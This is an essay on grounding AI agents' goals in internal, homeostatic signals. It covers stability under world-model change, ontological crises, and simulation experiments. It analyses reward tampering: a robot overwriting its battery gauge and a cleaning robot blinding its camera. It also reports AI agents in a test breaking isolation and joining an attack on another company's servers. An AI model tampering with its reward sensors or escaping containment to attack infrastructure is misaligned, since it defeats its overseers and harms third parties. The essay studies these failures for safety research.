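# AI Goals Grounded in Internal Signals: Stability When the World Model Changes, and Sensor Tampering

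## What does it mean to ground an AI's goals in its internal signals?

Most AI agents get their goals from outside. A designer writes a reward for winning a game, or people rate the agent's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they liked. Some researchers in neuroscience, robotics and machine learning propose that an agent could instead sense a few quantities inside itself, such as battery charge, temperature or mechanical strain, and get its goals from the need to keep them near fixed values. Hunger and thirst play roughly this role in animals. A hungry animal looks for food without being told to. It also keeps getting hungry however much its picture of the world changes, which is the part that interests people who work on AI safety.

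### Sensing the inside

Interoception is the sensing of the state of one's own body or machinery, while exteroception is the sensing of the outside world. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) gives glucose, oxygen and blood pressure as examples of what an animal monitors through interoception. *INTERO* (Maimon, Wald and colleagues), a formal vocabulary for robots that sense themselves, suggests battery level, temperature, power consumption and processor load as the nearest equivalents of heart rate and breathing. It also includes purely computational quantities, such as how long a decision takes.

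Internal and external signals are hard to separate, because the temperature of a room affects the temperature of a robot's processor. Maimon and colleagues separate them by a boundary that the room's effect has to pass through, in this case the robot's outer shell. Once you know the shell's temperature, you learn nothing more about the processor from the room's temperature. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket. Lee and colleagues treat human skin the same way.

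Measuring something inside a machine is also not enough. A laptop that shows its battery percentage has telemetry. If a low percentage makes the laptop dim its screen and put off a backup, the number affects what the machine does, and Maimon and colleagues would call it interoceptive. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) sets a much stricter standard, which the laptop probably doesn't meet. It requires one shared architecture in which the internal variables track the machine's condition against its limits, influence which action it picks, and take part in regulation over several timescales.

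The idea of limits comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within certain bounds if the system is to survive. According to Lee and colleagues, he wanted a definition of survival that didn't depend on biological material, so that it would cover machines in general. The online post *Cybernetics: Regulation In Biological Systems* reproduces his example of a mouse. Suppose we list every state in which the mouse is alive. If a threat only ever moves the mouse from one state on the list to another, the mouse always survives that threat. Survival is then the stability of a set of states, so theorems about stability apply to it. A robot whose charge must stay above zero has an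 essential variable in the same sense as the mouse.

### Setpoint, drive and reward

Bounds only determine whether a system is alive or dead, so a learning agent also needs a number to judge which of two actions is better.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to take the actions that bring the most reward. It normally takes the reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes a three-part account of where an animal's reward comes from.

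Write the internal state at time t as a list of N variables, H_t = (h_1,t, …, h_N,t). Each variable has a setpoint, the value that the system works to maintain; call the list of setpoints H*. The drive is the distance between the two:

D(H_t) = ( |h_1* − h_1,t|^n + … + |h_N* − h_N,t|^n )^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control the shape of the distance (with n = m = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance). The reward for a step is then the drive before it minus the drive after it:

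r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_t+1)

Homeostatic reward is positive when the internal state moves closer to its setpoint and negative when it moves away.

For example, a robot might have one internal variable, its battery charge, on a scale from 0 to 100 with a setpoint of 80. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from 80. At a charge of 50, the drive is 30² = 900. When the robot docks and charges to 70, the drive falls to 10² = 100, so the reward is 900 − 100 = 800.

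Because of the squaring, gaining 20 points of charge earns the robot 800 if it starts at 50 but 2,000 if it starts at 20, much as food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Going from 70 to 90 earns nothing, since the robot ends as far above the setpoint as it began below it. The reward also favours a certain gain over a gamble with the same average gain. Starting from 50, a certain gain of 10 points earns 500, while a coin flip between 20 points and none earns 400 on average. Keramati and Gutkin get the same patterns from their general formula and match them to animal behaviour. With several variables and m above 1, their formula also implies that a strong need of one kind lowers the reward from satisfying another. In their example, hunger makes playing chess less rewarding.

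If the robot just adds up its rewards, the intermediate drives cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last drive. A robot that goes straight from 50 to 80 collects 900. A robot that runs down to 10 and then charges to 80 collects −4,000 and then 4,900, which is also 900. Plain addition therefore gives it no reason to avoid nearly running out of charge on the way. Discounting, which means counting later rewards for less, gives it a reason. If each step's delay cuts a reward by a tenth, the direct route is still worth 900, but the route through 10 is worth −4,000 + 4,410 = 410.

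Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, as long as the agent discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted sum of drive lowest. An engineer can therefore train a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward and expect a machine that keeps itself stable.

### The number and the battery

The proof is about H, the physiological state itself, but a robot's software can't observe its battery's charge directly. It computes the drive from a gauge reading.

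Suppose the robot can write to the memory where the gauge stores its number, and it sets the number to 80. The drive, computed from the reading, drops from 900 to 0, and the robot earns 900. That is 100 more than it got for docking, without having to cross the room. The true charge is still 50 and falling. By the theorem's standard nothing has gone wrong, because the robot is keeping a quantity, the number in memory, exactly at its setpoint.

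So it matters a lot what the drive is about, and there are three candidates. It could be about the internal variable, the actual charge in the battery. It could be about the reading. Or it could be about the agent's own estimate or prediction of one of these, which it works out from the reading together with whatever else it knows (when it last docked, say, and how far it has driven since). In normal operation the three agree and nobody needs to distinguish them. They come apart when the robot overwrites the gauge:

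| The drive is about | Reward for docking (50 to 70) | Reward for overwriting the reading to 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the true charge | 800 | 0 |
| the reading | 800 | 900 |
| the robot's estimate of the true charge | 800 | 0 if the estimate allows for the overwriting, 900 if it just follows the reading |

Designers presumably want the first row. They can write that goal down but can't run it, because a program only has the numbers that reach it. The second row is the easiest to build. The third falls between the two, and its quality depends on how well the robot models its own battery and gauge. A robot that plans ahead can choose actions by the reading it expects to see or by the charge it expects to have, and the overwriting looks attractive only if it chooses by the expected reading.

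Researchers haven't settled on one row. Keramati and Gutkin define drive over the physiological state, but they also let an animal judge food before digesting it, by estimating its effect from taste and smell. Maimon and colleagues restrict themselves to signals that a sensor can observe, "even if with some degree of error". Candia-Rivera describes using estimates of the internal state as a primary reward signal, and lists accurate estimation as the first requirement for an interoceptive machine. Lee and colleagues attach the reward to the internal states themselves, but point to a standard mathematical framework for agents that must infer a state they can't fully observe. The difference is harmless for most of their purposes, because an agent that can't tamper with its own sensors only has to deal with ordinary measurement error.

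### Who proposes such agents, and why

The modern version of the proposal goes back to Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They observed that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals these are. They argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have a goal of its own, self-preservation, and that something like homeostasis (regulating the body to keep it in a condition compatible with life) might give a machine a source of motivation. They hoped such machines would have an equivalent of feelings and might, under some conditions, care about what they do.

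Lee and colleagues are less interested in feelings than in agents that can choose their own goals and cope with a changing environment, such as a robot in space that has to manage its own health with little human help. They propose giving the internal states their own dynamics, separate from those of the outside world, letting the two interact only through selected channels, and mapping the primary reward onto the internal states. They think this would help with some old problems in machine learning, such as deciding when to explore and when to stick with what already works. A hungry animal goes back to food it knows about while a sated one explores, so the internal state can guide the choice without a special bonus for novelty.

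Lee and colleagues also argue that internal states are a "universal and valuable context", which is their most important claim for safety. Internal states are valuable because they carry the reward, and universal because they keep guiding behaviour when the environment changes. For example, outdoor temperature swings through the year while the human body stays at around 36.5°C. Lee and colleagues add that the body has to work to stay this steady, through constant feedback.

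Candia-Rivera's interoceptive machine framework, from April 2026, is the most recent full design. It comes from a concern with machines that work closely with people, in dementia care for instance, where Candia-Rivera finds current systems too rigid. The framework has a homeostatic part, which keeps internal variables in bounds, an allostatic part, which anticipates trouble, and an enactive part, which has the agent seek out new data by acting. The homeostatic part differs from Keramati and Gutkin's in two ways. Each variable has a preferred range where theirs has a single setpoint, and the agent still has an ordinary task:

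r_t = r_task − λ · c_H

Here c_H is a penalty for internal variables outside their ranges, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. If a charge of 50 is out of range, a robot that sits idle at 50 is penalized at every step under this rule, whereas under Keramati and Gutkin's rule its reward would be zero. Candia-Rivera suggests that the subtraction may stop task success from making up for severe internal damage. But with a fixed λ and a finite penalty, a large enough task reward still outweighs any given amount of damage, so the protection depends entirely on how the designer sets these values.

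Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, make the safety argument directly in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They want to extend the idea to the models behind today's chatbots. These models have no battery to run down, and their internal variables would instead be things like uncertainty, processing load and confidence, according to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'* Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, argues there that a system without internal penalties has no reason of its own to resist manipulation or avoid overconfident mistakes. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet built internal embodiment in the biological sense into these models, so this is still a research programme.

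In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, supposedly in isolation from one another. They broke out, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went back to work when another agent urged it on. Zador thinks the agents knew but didn't care, where "know" means that the system represents a fact somewhere and "care" means that the fact changes what it does. Zador argues that brains show how to make a system act on what it knows, because a few basic wants have lasting control over the brain's much larger cognitive system.

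This is an odd safety proposal, because most safety researchers do not want a machine with a strong interest in its own survival. The proposal's appeal must be that the machine's goals are durable, and a designer might hope to get that durability with a less worrying set of variables.

### Two ways it could go wrong

Lee and colleagues write mainly about a changing environment. A capable agent also changes its world model, the learned picture of what exists and how things behave that it uses to predict and plan. Suppose a warehouse robot's goal is to keep certain boxes in room B, but after retraining its world model contains only coordinates and obstacles, so it is unclear what the robot should do. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its new world model no longer contains, a problem that Peter de Blanc analysed in 2011. The charging robot seems to escape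 this problem because its gauge reads 50 both before and after retraining, which is still 30 short of 80.

The other worry is wireheading, obtaining reward by acting on the reward channel or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, repeats a standard example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its sensors register no mess, so it switches off its camera. Overwriting the battery gauge does the same to an internal signal. Both are sensor tampering, a kind of wireheading that changes a reading without changing the variable it is meant to measure. Kiefer doubts that homeostatic rewards would solve this problem in a digital agent, arguing that real motivation depends on the physics of living things, which a simulated agent lacks.

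Two questions remain. When an agent's world model changes, do its internal drives, and the goals it has learned from them, keep the same meaning? And do those drives give the agent a reason to falsify its own sensors? The charging robot has such a reason, at least if its drive is about the reading and it can get at the memory, because tampering scores 100 points more than not tampering.

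## Why would a drive over internal signals survive a new world model?

The warehouse robot had a goal about room B, but its new world model had no rooms. A drive based on a battery gauge seems to avoid this problem. It's easier to see how after looking at a direct fix, such as the one Peter de Blanc worked out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

### Translating a goal into a new model

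De Blanc's motivating example is an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Although its new model of the world is better, the agent can't tell how good any state in that model is.

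His formal version uses small models, each with a finite list of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor symbol, which is all the agent observes. Call the old model's states O₀ and the new model's states O₁. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each old state:

U: O₀ → ℝ

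To score a new state, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. De Blanc lets the map be uncertain, so φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The translated goal is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to be close to one-to-one when the models are nearly the same. So he adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and picks the pair that lets each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, you can run that model directly, or you can translate the state into old terms, take the action there, and translate the result back. With good maps, the two results agree for every action and in both directions,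 and so do the predicted sensor symbols. De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and his program searches for the maps that minimize the total.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes it is in a row of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search found several different solutions depending on where it started, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

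| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Translated utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. This meets the standard in *Extension & Universality* (2015) that any good change of ontology (the kinds of things and states that a model recognises) should leave the best decision unchanged.

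The map loses information in the middle, though. If you translate new cell 3 into old terms and back again, you return to cell 3 with a probability of only 0.276, while the two ends always return to themselves. De Blanc describes the round trip as close to perfect, which seems generous for that cell. The loss would matter if the agent had instead wanted to stand in old cell 3, one step from the right end. The same map would then give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.496, but nothing in the original goal determines whether the middle cell should be worth about half as much.

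De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. One extra cell is also a mild change. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that people have treated problems of varying difficulty as a single problem. It counts changes in how finely a model divides the world as one broad category of these problems.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a much worse case. An AI is supposed to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Its programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so they let it consider only universes made of classical atoms, and they have it count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Then the AI sees evidence of quantum physics. Because it can't consider a quantum universe, its simplest remaining explanation is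 a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the AI's webcam shows. The AI therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and we can't predict what it would do in ours. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus. Arbital reports that nobody has a formula for doing this, and de Blanc's map is at best a candidate for small finite models.

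People's values seem to survive discoveries about physics fairly well. For example, people still loved their children after physicists discovered quarks. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that this is because everything humans value exists in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so our values survive even radical changes in our knowledge of the low level. They leave open what happens when the high level changes. But their observation suggests a strategy of defining a goal in terms of something that stays the same when the world model is revised.

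### Goals about percepts

De Blanc considers a utility function defined over percepts. An agent can replace its whole world model, but the set of percept sequences it could receive, meaning everything its sensors could report over time, stays the same. The utility function therefore doesn't have to be translated into the new model.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way. It has unlimited computing power and always tries to maximise the numbers arriving on its reward channel. Its hypotheses about the world are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. As Arbital explains, a programmer who examined one of these programs would have no general way to identify which parts of it represent diamonds. The programmer would know what the program's outputs mean, however, because they are predictions of AIXI's next input. So AIXI can pursue goals about its inputs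 but not about diamonds.

In the corridor, a utility function could assign 1 to the symbol for "right end" and 0 to the other symbols. Only cell 4 produces that symbol in the old model, and only cell 5 produces it in the new one. The agent walks to the right end under both models, and nobody has to search for φ. But cells 2 and 3 look identical in the old model, so a utility function over what the agent currently sees can't value cell 3 differently from cell 2.

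De Blanc rejects the approach anyway, because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. He would rather write the goal into the utility function than leave it in an external system that the agent might try to manipulate. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a person who wants an apricot on a plate and presses a button to reward the agent when they see one. A fake apricot that fools the person earns the agent the same reward.

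De Blanc's objection is weaker when the designer wants a robot to keep its own battery charged, because the gauge measures that battery directly. Far fewer things can cause a false gauge reading than a false camera image of an apricot. The objection still applies, because the reading is only a proxy for the charge.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the stability of internal signals goes like this:

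1. A fixed circuit computes the drive from the readings and from nothing else.
2. Learning changes the world model but leaves the circuit and the sensors alone.
3. The world model affects only which readings the agent expects, and through them which actions it picks.
4. So the same change in readings earns the same reward, whatever world model the agent has.

For an agent that looks one step ahead, the value of an action a under a world model M is

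V_M(a) = Σ_o P_M(o | a) · [D(o_now) − D(o)]

Here o_now is the current reading, o is a possible next reading, P_M(o | a) is the probability that model M gives to o after action a, and D is the drive. M appears only in the probability, so a new model changes the probabilities but not the part in square brackets.

Take the charging robot again, with a setpoint of 80, a reading of 50 and a drive equal to the squared distance, 900. According to its old theory, docks are places where batteries fill up, and any dock adds 20 points. There is one dock nearby and another across the building, so it uses the near one. After retraining, its model contains no docks. It contains coils in the floor that pass energy to a coil in the robot's base, and the amount depends on the gap between them. The near coil sits too deep, so the new theory predicts a gain of 5 points there and 25 points at the far one. Ignoring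 the charge it spends on the trip, the robot's calculations look like this:

| | Old theory | New theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward at the near dock | 800 | 275 |
| Expected reward at the far dock | 800 | 875 |
| Reward if the reading really goes from 50 to 75 | 875 | 875 |

The robot now crosses the building to charge. Its forecasts and behaviour have changed, but it scores what actually happens the same way in both columns. The warehouse robot couldn't fill in the last row, because it no longer has the terms its designers used to define the score.

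Fixed scoring also helps the robot notice its mistakes. If the far coil is dead, the reading stays at 50 and the reward is 0 instead of the 875 the theory predicted. Changing the theory can't turn that 0 into a success. But the robot may run out of power before it can correct a mistake. If its new theory wrongly predicts that sunlight charges batteries, it may sit by a window until its battery is empty, even though its goal hasn't changed.

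Premise 1, that the circuit uses only the readings, holds if the drive comes straight from the gauge. It fails if the drive comes from the robot's estimate of its charge, because that estimate depends on the model. Suppose the new theory also implies that the gauge reads 10 points too high just after charging. The robot docks, and the reading goes from 50 to 70. A drive over the reading gives it 800 under either theory. A drive over the estimate gives it 800 under the old theory but 500 under the new one, because the estimated charge after docking is now only 60.

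If the new theory is right, 500 is the better score, so a change in scoring isn't always a fault. The designer therefore faces a trade-off. A drive over the reading is stable because it doesn't depend on anything else the robot knows, which is also why overwriting the gauge would satisfy it. A drive over the estimate can allow for a faulty gauge, but it changes whenever the robot's beliefs about gauges change.

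Premise 2, that learning leaves the circuit and sensors unchanged, depends partly on how engineers build the robot. If the drive is a few lines of code outside the learned network, retraining the network won't alter it. If the robot is one large network that engineers train end to end, there may be no separate circuit to protect. De Blanc assumes that the possible sensor and motor symbols are fixed properties of the agent's body, and he leaves the case of replaced sensors to anyone who wants to extend his method.

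Demski and Garrabrant raise a problem with premise 3, that the model affects only forecasts and choices. AIXI sits outside its environment and receives inputs through a clean channel. A real agent is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings and has no well-defined input and output channels. The robot's gauge and the chip that computes the drive are both physical objects. A good enough world model will include both alongside the coils, and the robot's actions can then affect them like anything else.

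The argument also applies only to the drive, not to goals the robot has learned. If the robot had come to value being near docks, that goal was about docks, so the robot now has the same problem with docks that the warehouse robot had with rooms.

### Why a brain might need a fixed circuit

The stability argument assumes a fixed circuit. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has an account of why brains would have one. His *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026) divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of its volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, is a Learning Subsystem, whose outputs start out random and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem, whose basic rules come from the genome. The Steering Subsystem sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. When an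 animal is under-nourished, for example, its Steering Subsystem makes it hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and growth.

The steering part can't read the animal's world model. Byrnes gives grades, debt, popularity and soy sauce as examples of concepts that the steering part has no information about unless some other mechanism supplies it.

Byrnes illustrates this with a mouse. An expanding dark blob in the upper part of a mouse's visual field often means that a bird is coming, so the mouse benefits from running away from such blobs from birth. Its visual cortex may or may not eventually learn to detect them. Even if it does, which neurons will detect them isn't fixed in advance, so the genome can't connect those neurons to the running-away circuit. Byrnes thinks this is why the steering part has its own visual processor, the superior colliculus, which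 some people have taken for a redundant piece of bad design.

Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) applies the same reasoning to ontological crises. Turner argues that when you learn that animals are made of cells, your genome can't detect that your ontology is expanding and then run an inborn procedure to help you through it. So humans probably don't inherit anything like de Blanc's φ. However, the genome can use signals that arrive at predictable places, such as the retinal cells that send signals to the brain.

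Turner doubts that the genome can directly access learned concepts, even if they usually form in roughly predictable places. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people also care about others. Turner puts only about a 3% chance on the genome having direct access to several interesting mental events of this kind.

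If this is right, innate drives are stable because their circuits have to work before the animal has any world model. Such a circuit can't depend on the details of a world model, so replacing the model later doesn't break it.

It also gives a reason to expect internal signals in particular. Jan, a commenter under Turner's post, pointed out that organisms without neurons look for food and avoid danger, so evolution had regulatory systems long before it had brains. Jan argued that evolution then connected brains to these older systems and specified most goals in interoceptive variables. On this view, the genome fixes "not hungry" as the desired state, and the learning part discovers that apples exist. Another participant accepted much of this but didn't see how it would make love of one's family any easier to specify.

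The biology is unsettled. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among those who would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If some concepts are built into the cortex, innate circuits might be able to refer to them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the theory as far from validated in its details, but cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly as you'd expect if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there. A robot can have a fixed drive circuit whether or not animals do, so engineers don't have to wait for neuroscientists to settle the matter.

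### What a fixed circuit can recognise

This stability limits the circuit to rewarding what it can recognise without help from the learned model. It can reward eating sugar, because taste receptors respond to sugar whatever the animal believes about food. Human flourishing is beyond it, because no sensor responds to flourishing and recognising it takes a great deal of knowledge about people, all of which is in the learned model and subject to change.

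A designer could try to get around this by training a detector on many labelled examples of people flourishing and connecting it to the drive. But the detector would take its input from the learned model. If the designer freezes the detector, the model may change so that the detector responds to something else. If the designer keeps training it, someone has to keep supplying correct labels, including for situations that nobody foresaw. Either way, changes in the model can again affect the goal, which the fixed circuit was supposed to prevent.

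The same limit applies to Byrnes's list of drives that programmers might want to give a future AI. One, a drive to increase a company's bank balance, would be easy to compute because the balance is already a number. Another is a drive to do whatever the AI's human supervisor wants, and Byrnes notes that no one knows how to implement it.

The stability argument also applies to signals from outside the body, such as the bank balance and the mouse's bird detector. Both would still be scored the same way after a change of world model, because each signal is simple enough for a fixed circuit to read. Internal signals such as charge and temperature are good candidates because they are simple and the sensor sits right next to what it measures, but their stability comes from the fixed circuit, not from being internal.

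## Do agents driven by internal signals cope better with change in experiments?

The stability argument is about how an agent scores outcomes, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well in a changed world. Candia-Rivera expects interoceptive reinforcement learning to keep agents working when outside conditions shift, but offers this as a prospect. Researchers have run relevant experiments since 2000, nearly all in small simulations, and the results depend heavily on the kind of change they introduced.

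### A metabolism steered from inside

A 2016 simulation of a primitive metabolism gives the cleanest comparison. Its two variables are A, the concentration of the chemicals that make up the organism, and F, the concentration of food around it. The organism's chemicals turn food into more of themselves and also break down. The organism counts as alive while A stays between 0 and 8, so A is an essential variable in Ashby's sense.

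The organism's behaviour can raise or lower the food level around it, much as a bacterium can swim to a richer spot. The researchers compared three rules for doing this:

- The external rule raises F when it is below 1.2 and lowers it when it is above. It ignores A.
- The internal rule raises F when A is below 4 and lowers it when A is above 4. It ignores F.
- The "emulatory" rule also uses only the inside of the organism, but it imitates the external rule. It works out how much food there must be from the way A is changing, using the normal reaction rates, and holds that estimate at 1.2.

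The third rule makes the comparison fair. While the chemistry is normal, its estimate is exact, so it acts the same as the external rule and keeps the agent alive from the same starting states. If the two rules behave differently after a change, the reason can't be that one was better tuned to begin with.

The researchers then altered the chemistry by trying nine settings for each of three rate constants, giving 729 altered organisms. They ran each rule on each organism from 16,384 starting combinations of A and F. The two internal rules kept the organism alive in many conditions where the external rule didn't, although the external rule did better than the simple internal one in a few cases. In a harsher test, the researchers made 13 different changes to how many units of each chemical the main reaction uses and produces. With either internal rule, the organism could still survive from some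 starting states under every change, compared with only 5 of the 13 for the external rule.

If the organism turns food into itself at half the normal rate, the external rule still returns F to 1.2, which is now too little food to keep the organism alive, whatever state it starts in. The internal rule keeps raising F as long as A is low, and A settles at the same level as before.

The emulatory rule also succeeds, because its estimate of the food level is wrong. The estimate is still based on the old rate, so when growth runs at half speed, the estimate is half the real level. Holding the estimate at 1.2 therefore holds the real food level at 2.4, which is what the slower metabolism needs.

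The researchers explain the result by noting that the environment strongly affects an organism's internal state, while the internal state hardly affects the environment unless the organism's behaviour responds to it. The internal state therefore reflects changes in the environment, in the body, and in how the two interact. A rule that responds only to the environment misses the last two. A thermostat has the same advantage over a heating schedule based on the weather forecast, because it turns up the heating if someone breaks a window.

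This is a convincing demonstration of feedback, but I would not read much more into it. Engineers have long known that it helps to measure the thing you want to control. The test scored survival, which was defined by A, the same variable that the internal rule regulates. If the test had scored how close the food level stayed to 1.2, the external rule would have done better. The external rule also couldn't learn. An organism that monitored its surroundings and revised its target whenever its growth slowed might have done just as well, although it would then be using an internal signal too.

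Another, less obvious limit is that eating food still made more organism in every altered version, even though the amounts and speeds changed. The rule "low on A, get more food" therefore always helped. If food had become poisonous, an organism following this rule would have responded to the damage by seeking more food. The researchers suggest that internally steered behaviour can adjust to a resource that turns toxic, but that must depend on the organism having another option, such as leaving.

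### Robots that rewire themselves

Designers usually want a machine to do something besides stay alive. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo gave simulated robots an outside task, driving towards a series of lights, and then reversed their visual field.

The internal variables in this experiment are the activity levels of the robot's artificial neurons. Each neuron has a range, and its connections change only when its activity is outside that range. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select robots that reached the lights and kept their neurons in range. He then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, so that a light on the left looked like a light on the right.

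The robots lost the ability to approach lights. In most cases this also pushed their neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. After a long period of driving badly, they approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

The robots recovered because evolution had favoured networks in which approaching lights and keeping neurons in range went together. The rule for changing connections doesn't include light, so a robot could in principle find a set of connections that keeps every neuron in range while it drives steadily into the dark, and its connections would then stop changing.

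An extended version from 2008 supports this reading. The simpler networks were selected only for a positive link between stable neurons and stable behaviour. The extended networks were also selected for neurons that went out of range whenever the robot strayed from the desired behaviour. They adapted much better to changes in the robot's body, including changes they had not been exposed to before. *Homeostatic* control preserved an outside goal here, but only after the designers had worked hard to link that goal to the internal variables.

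Pitonakova (2013), in *Ultrastable Neuroendocrine Robot Controller*, made that tie by hand. Her simulated robot had to wander, avoid obstacles, collect minerals and recharge. A neuron connected to a proximity sensor is very active while an object is close. If it stays very active for too long, a quantity called irritation builds up until the neuron randomly alters its connections to the wheels. The neuron's activity falls only when the robot moves away from the object. To protect arrangements that work, Pitonakova made older connections less likely to change. The chance of a change falls from 100% for a new connection to 20% for one that has lasted about 167 seconds. The robot configured itself to do all four jobs to some extent, and it tolerated or adapted to a number of changes in its body and surroundings without having a model of its body. *Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged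 robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (2015) extended this family of controllers from wheeled to legged robots.

These robots adapted to a reversal of direction, which the metabolism never had to do, but only after a long search. Pitonakova mentions the concern that random rewiring could take a long time, and this problem seems likely to get worse as networks grow. Unlike a simulated robot, a real one with 50% charge could run out of power if it drove the wrong way for too long.

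### A classifier that sets its own learning rate

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) applies the idea to ordinary machine learning. Its agent is a small neural network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits or of clothes. The agent's internal variable is its own learning rate, the number that determines how much the network changes in response to each example. The network can't keep up with a changing world if the rate is too low, and it keeps overwriting what it has learned if the rate is too high.

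The digits act as food or drugs. A digit from 5 to 9 raises the learning rate and a digit from 0 to 4 lowers it, and the network can take or leave what it is offered. Once every 100 pictures or so, it goes through these steps:

1. It classifies the current picture, say as a 7. Taking a 7 would raise its learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0055.
2. It simulates a version of itself that trains on the last 100 pictures and their correct labels at 0.0055, and checks how many of those pictures that version gets right.
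3. It does the same at 0.005.
4. It takes the 7 only if the first version did better.

Man and colleagues changed the world by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen classes. For example, every picture of a zero might now count as a nine, and every nine as a zero. They varied the number of swaps from 0 to 500 per pass through the data. At 500, a swap occurred about once every 100 pictures.

When nothing changed, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was slightly less accurate, and the gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per pass. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. Results from a third network, whose learning rate drifted at random, varied widely. Man and colleagues ran each condition 20 times and found the same pattern for digits and clothes.

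They also alternated calm and stormy periods. The homeostatic network recovered quickly when a storm began and had the best average accuracy. But it hardly lowered its learning rate when calm returned, so it could do relatively poorly in later calm periods. Unlike a typical homeostatic variable, the learning rate has no setpoint to return to. The network changes the rate whenever doing so improves its score on recent labelled examples.

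Those labels are the main problem with using this as evidence for internal goals, because the agent decides what is good for it by checking its answers against correct ones that come from outside. If someone fed it false labels, it would tune itself to those. Its stored examples also reveal every swap, so it never has to notice from its own condition alone that the world has changed.

The danger to the network also seems smaller than Man and colleagues suggest. They call the network vulnerable because misclassifying a digit could make it mispredict the digit's effect on it. But in their published pseudocode, the network's predicted label determines the effect on its learning rate. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, it gets the effect of a 7, as it predicted. The mistake changes which option is available to it, but can't harm it the way eating a misidentified food could poison an animal.

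So the experiment mainly shows that when labels change very fast, a network that can raise its learning rate beats one that can't. The homeostatic network's rate climbed and then levelled off at 500 swaps, and a constant rate set at that level would have been a much stronger baseline than the fixed rate of 0.005. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with ADAM, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of its updates, though they doubt that its accumulation of old gradients makes sense when the labels keep changing.

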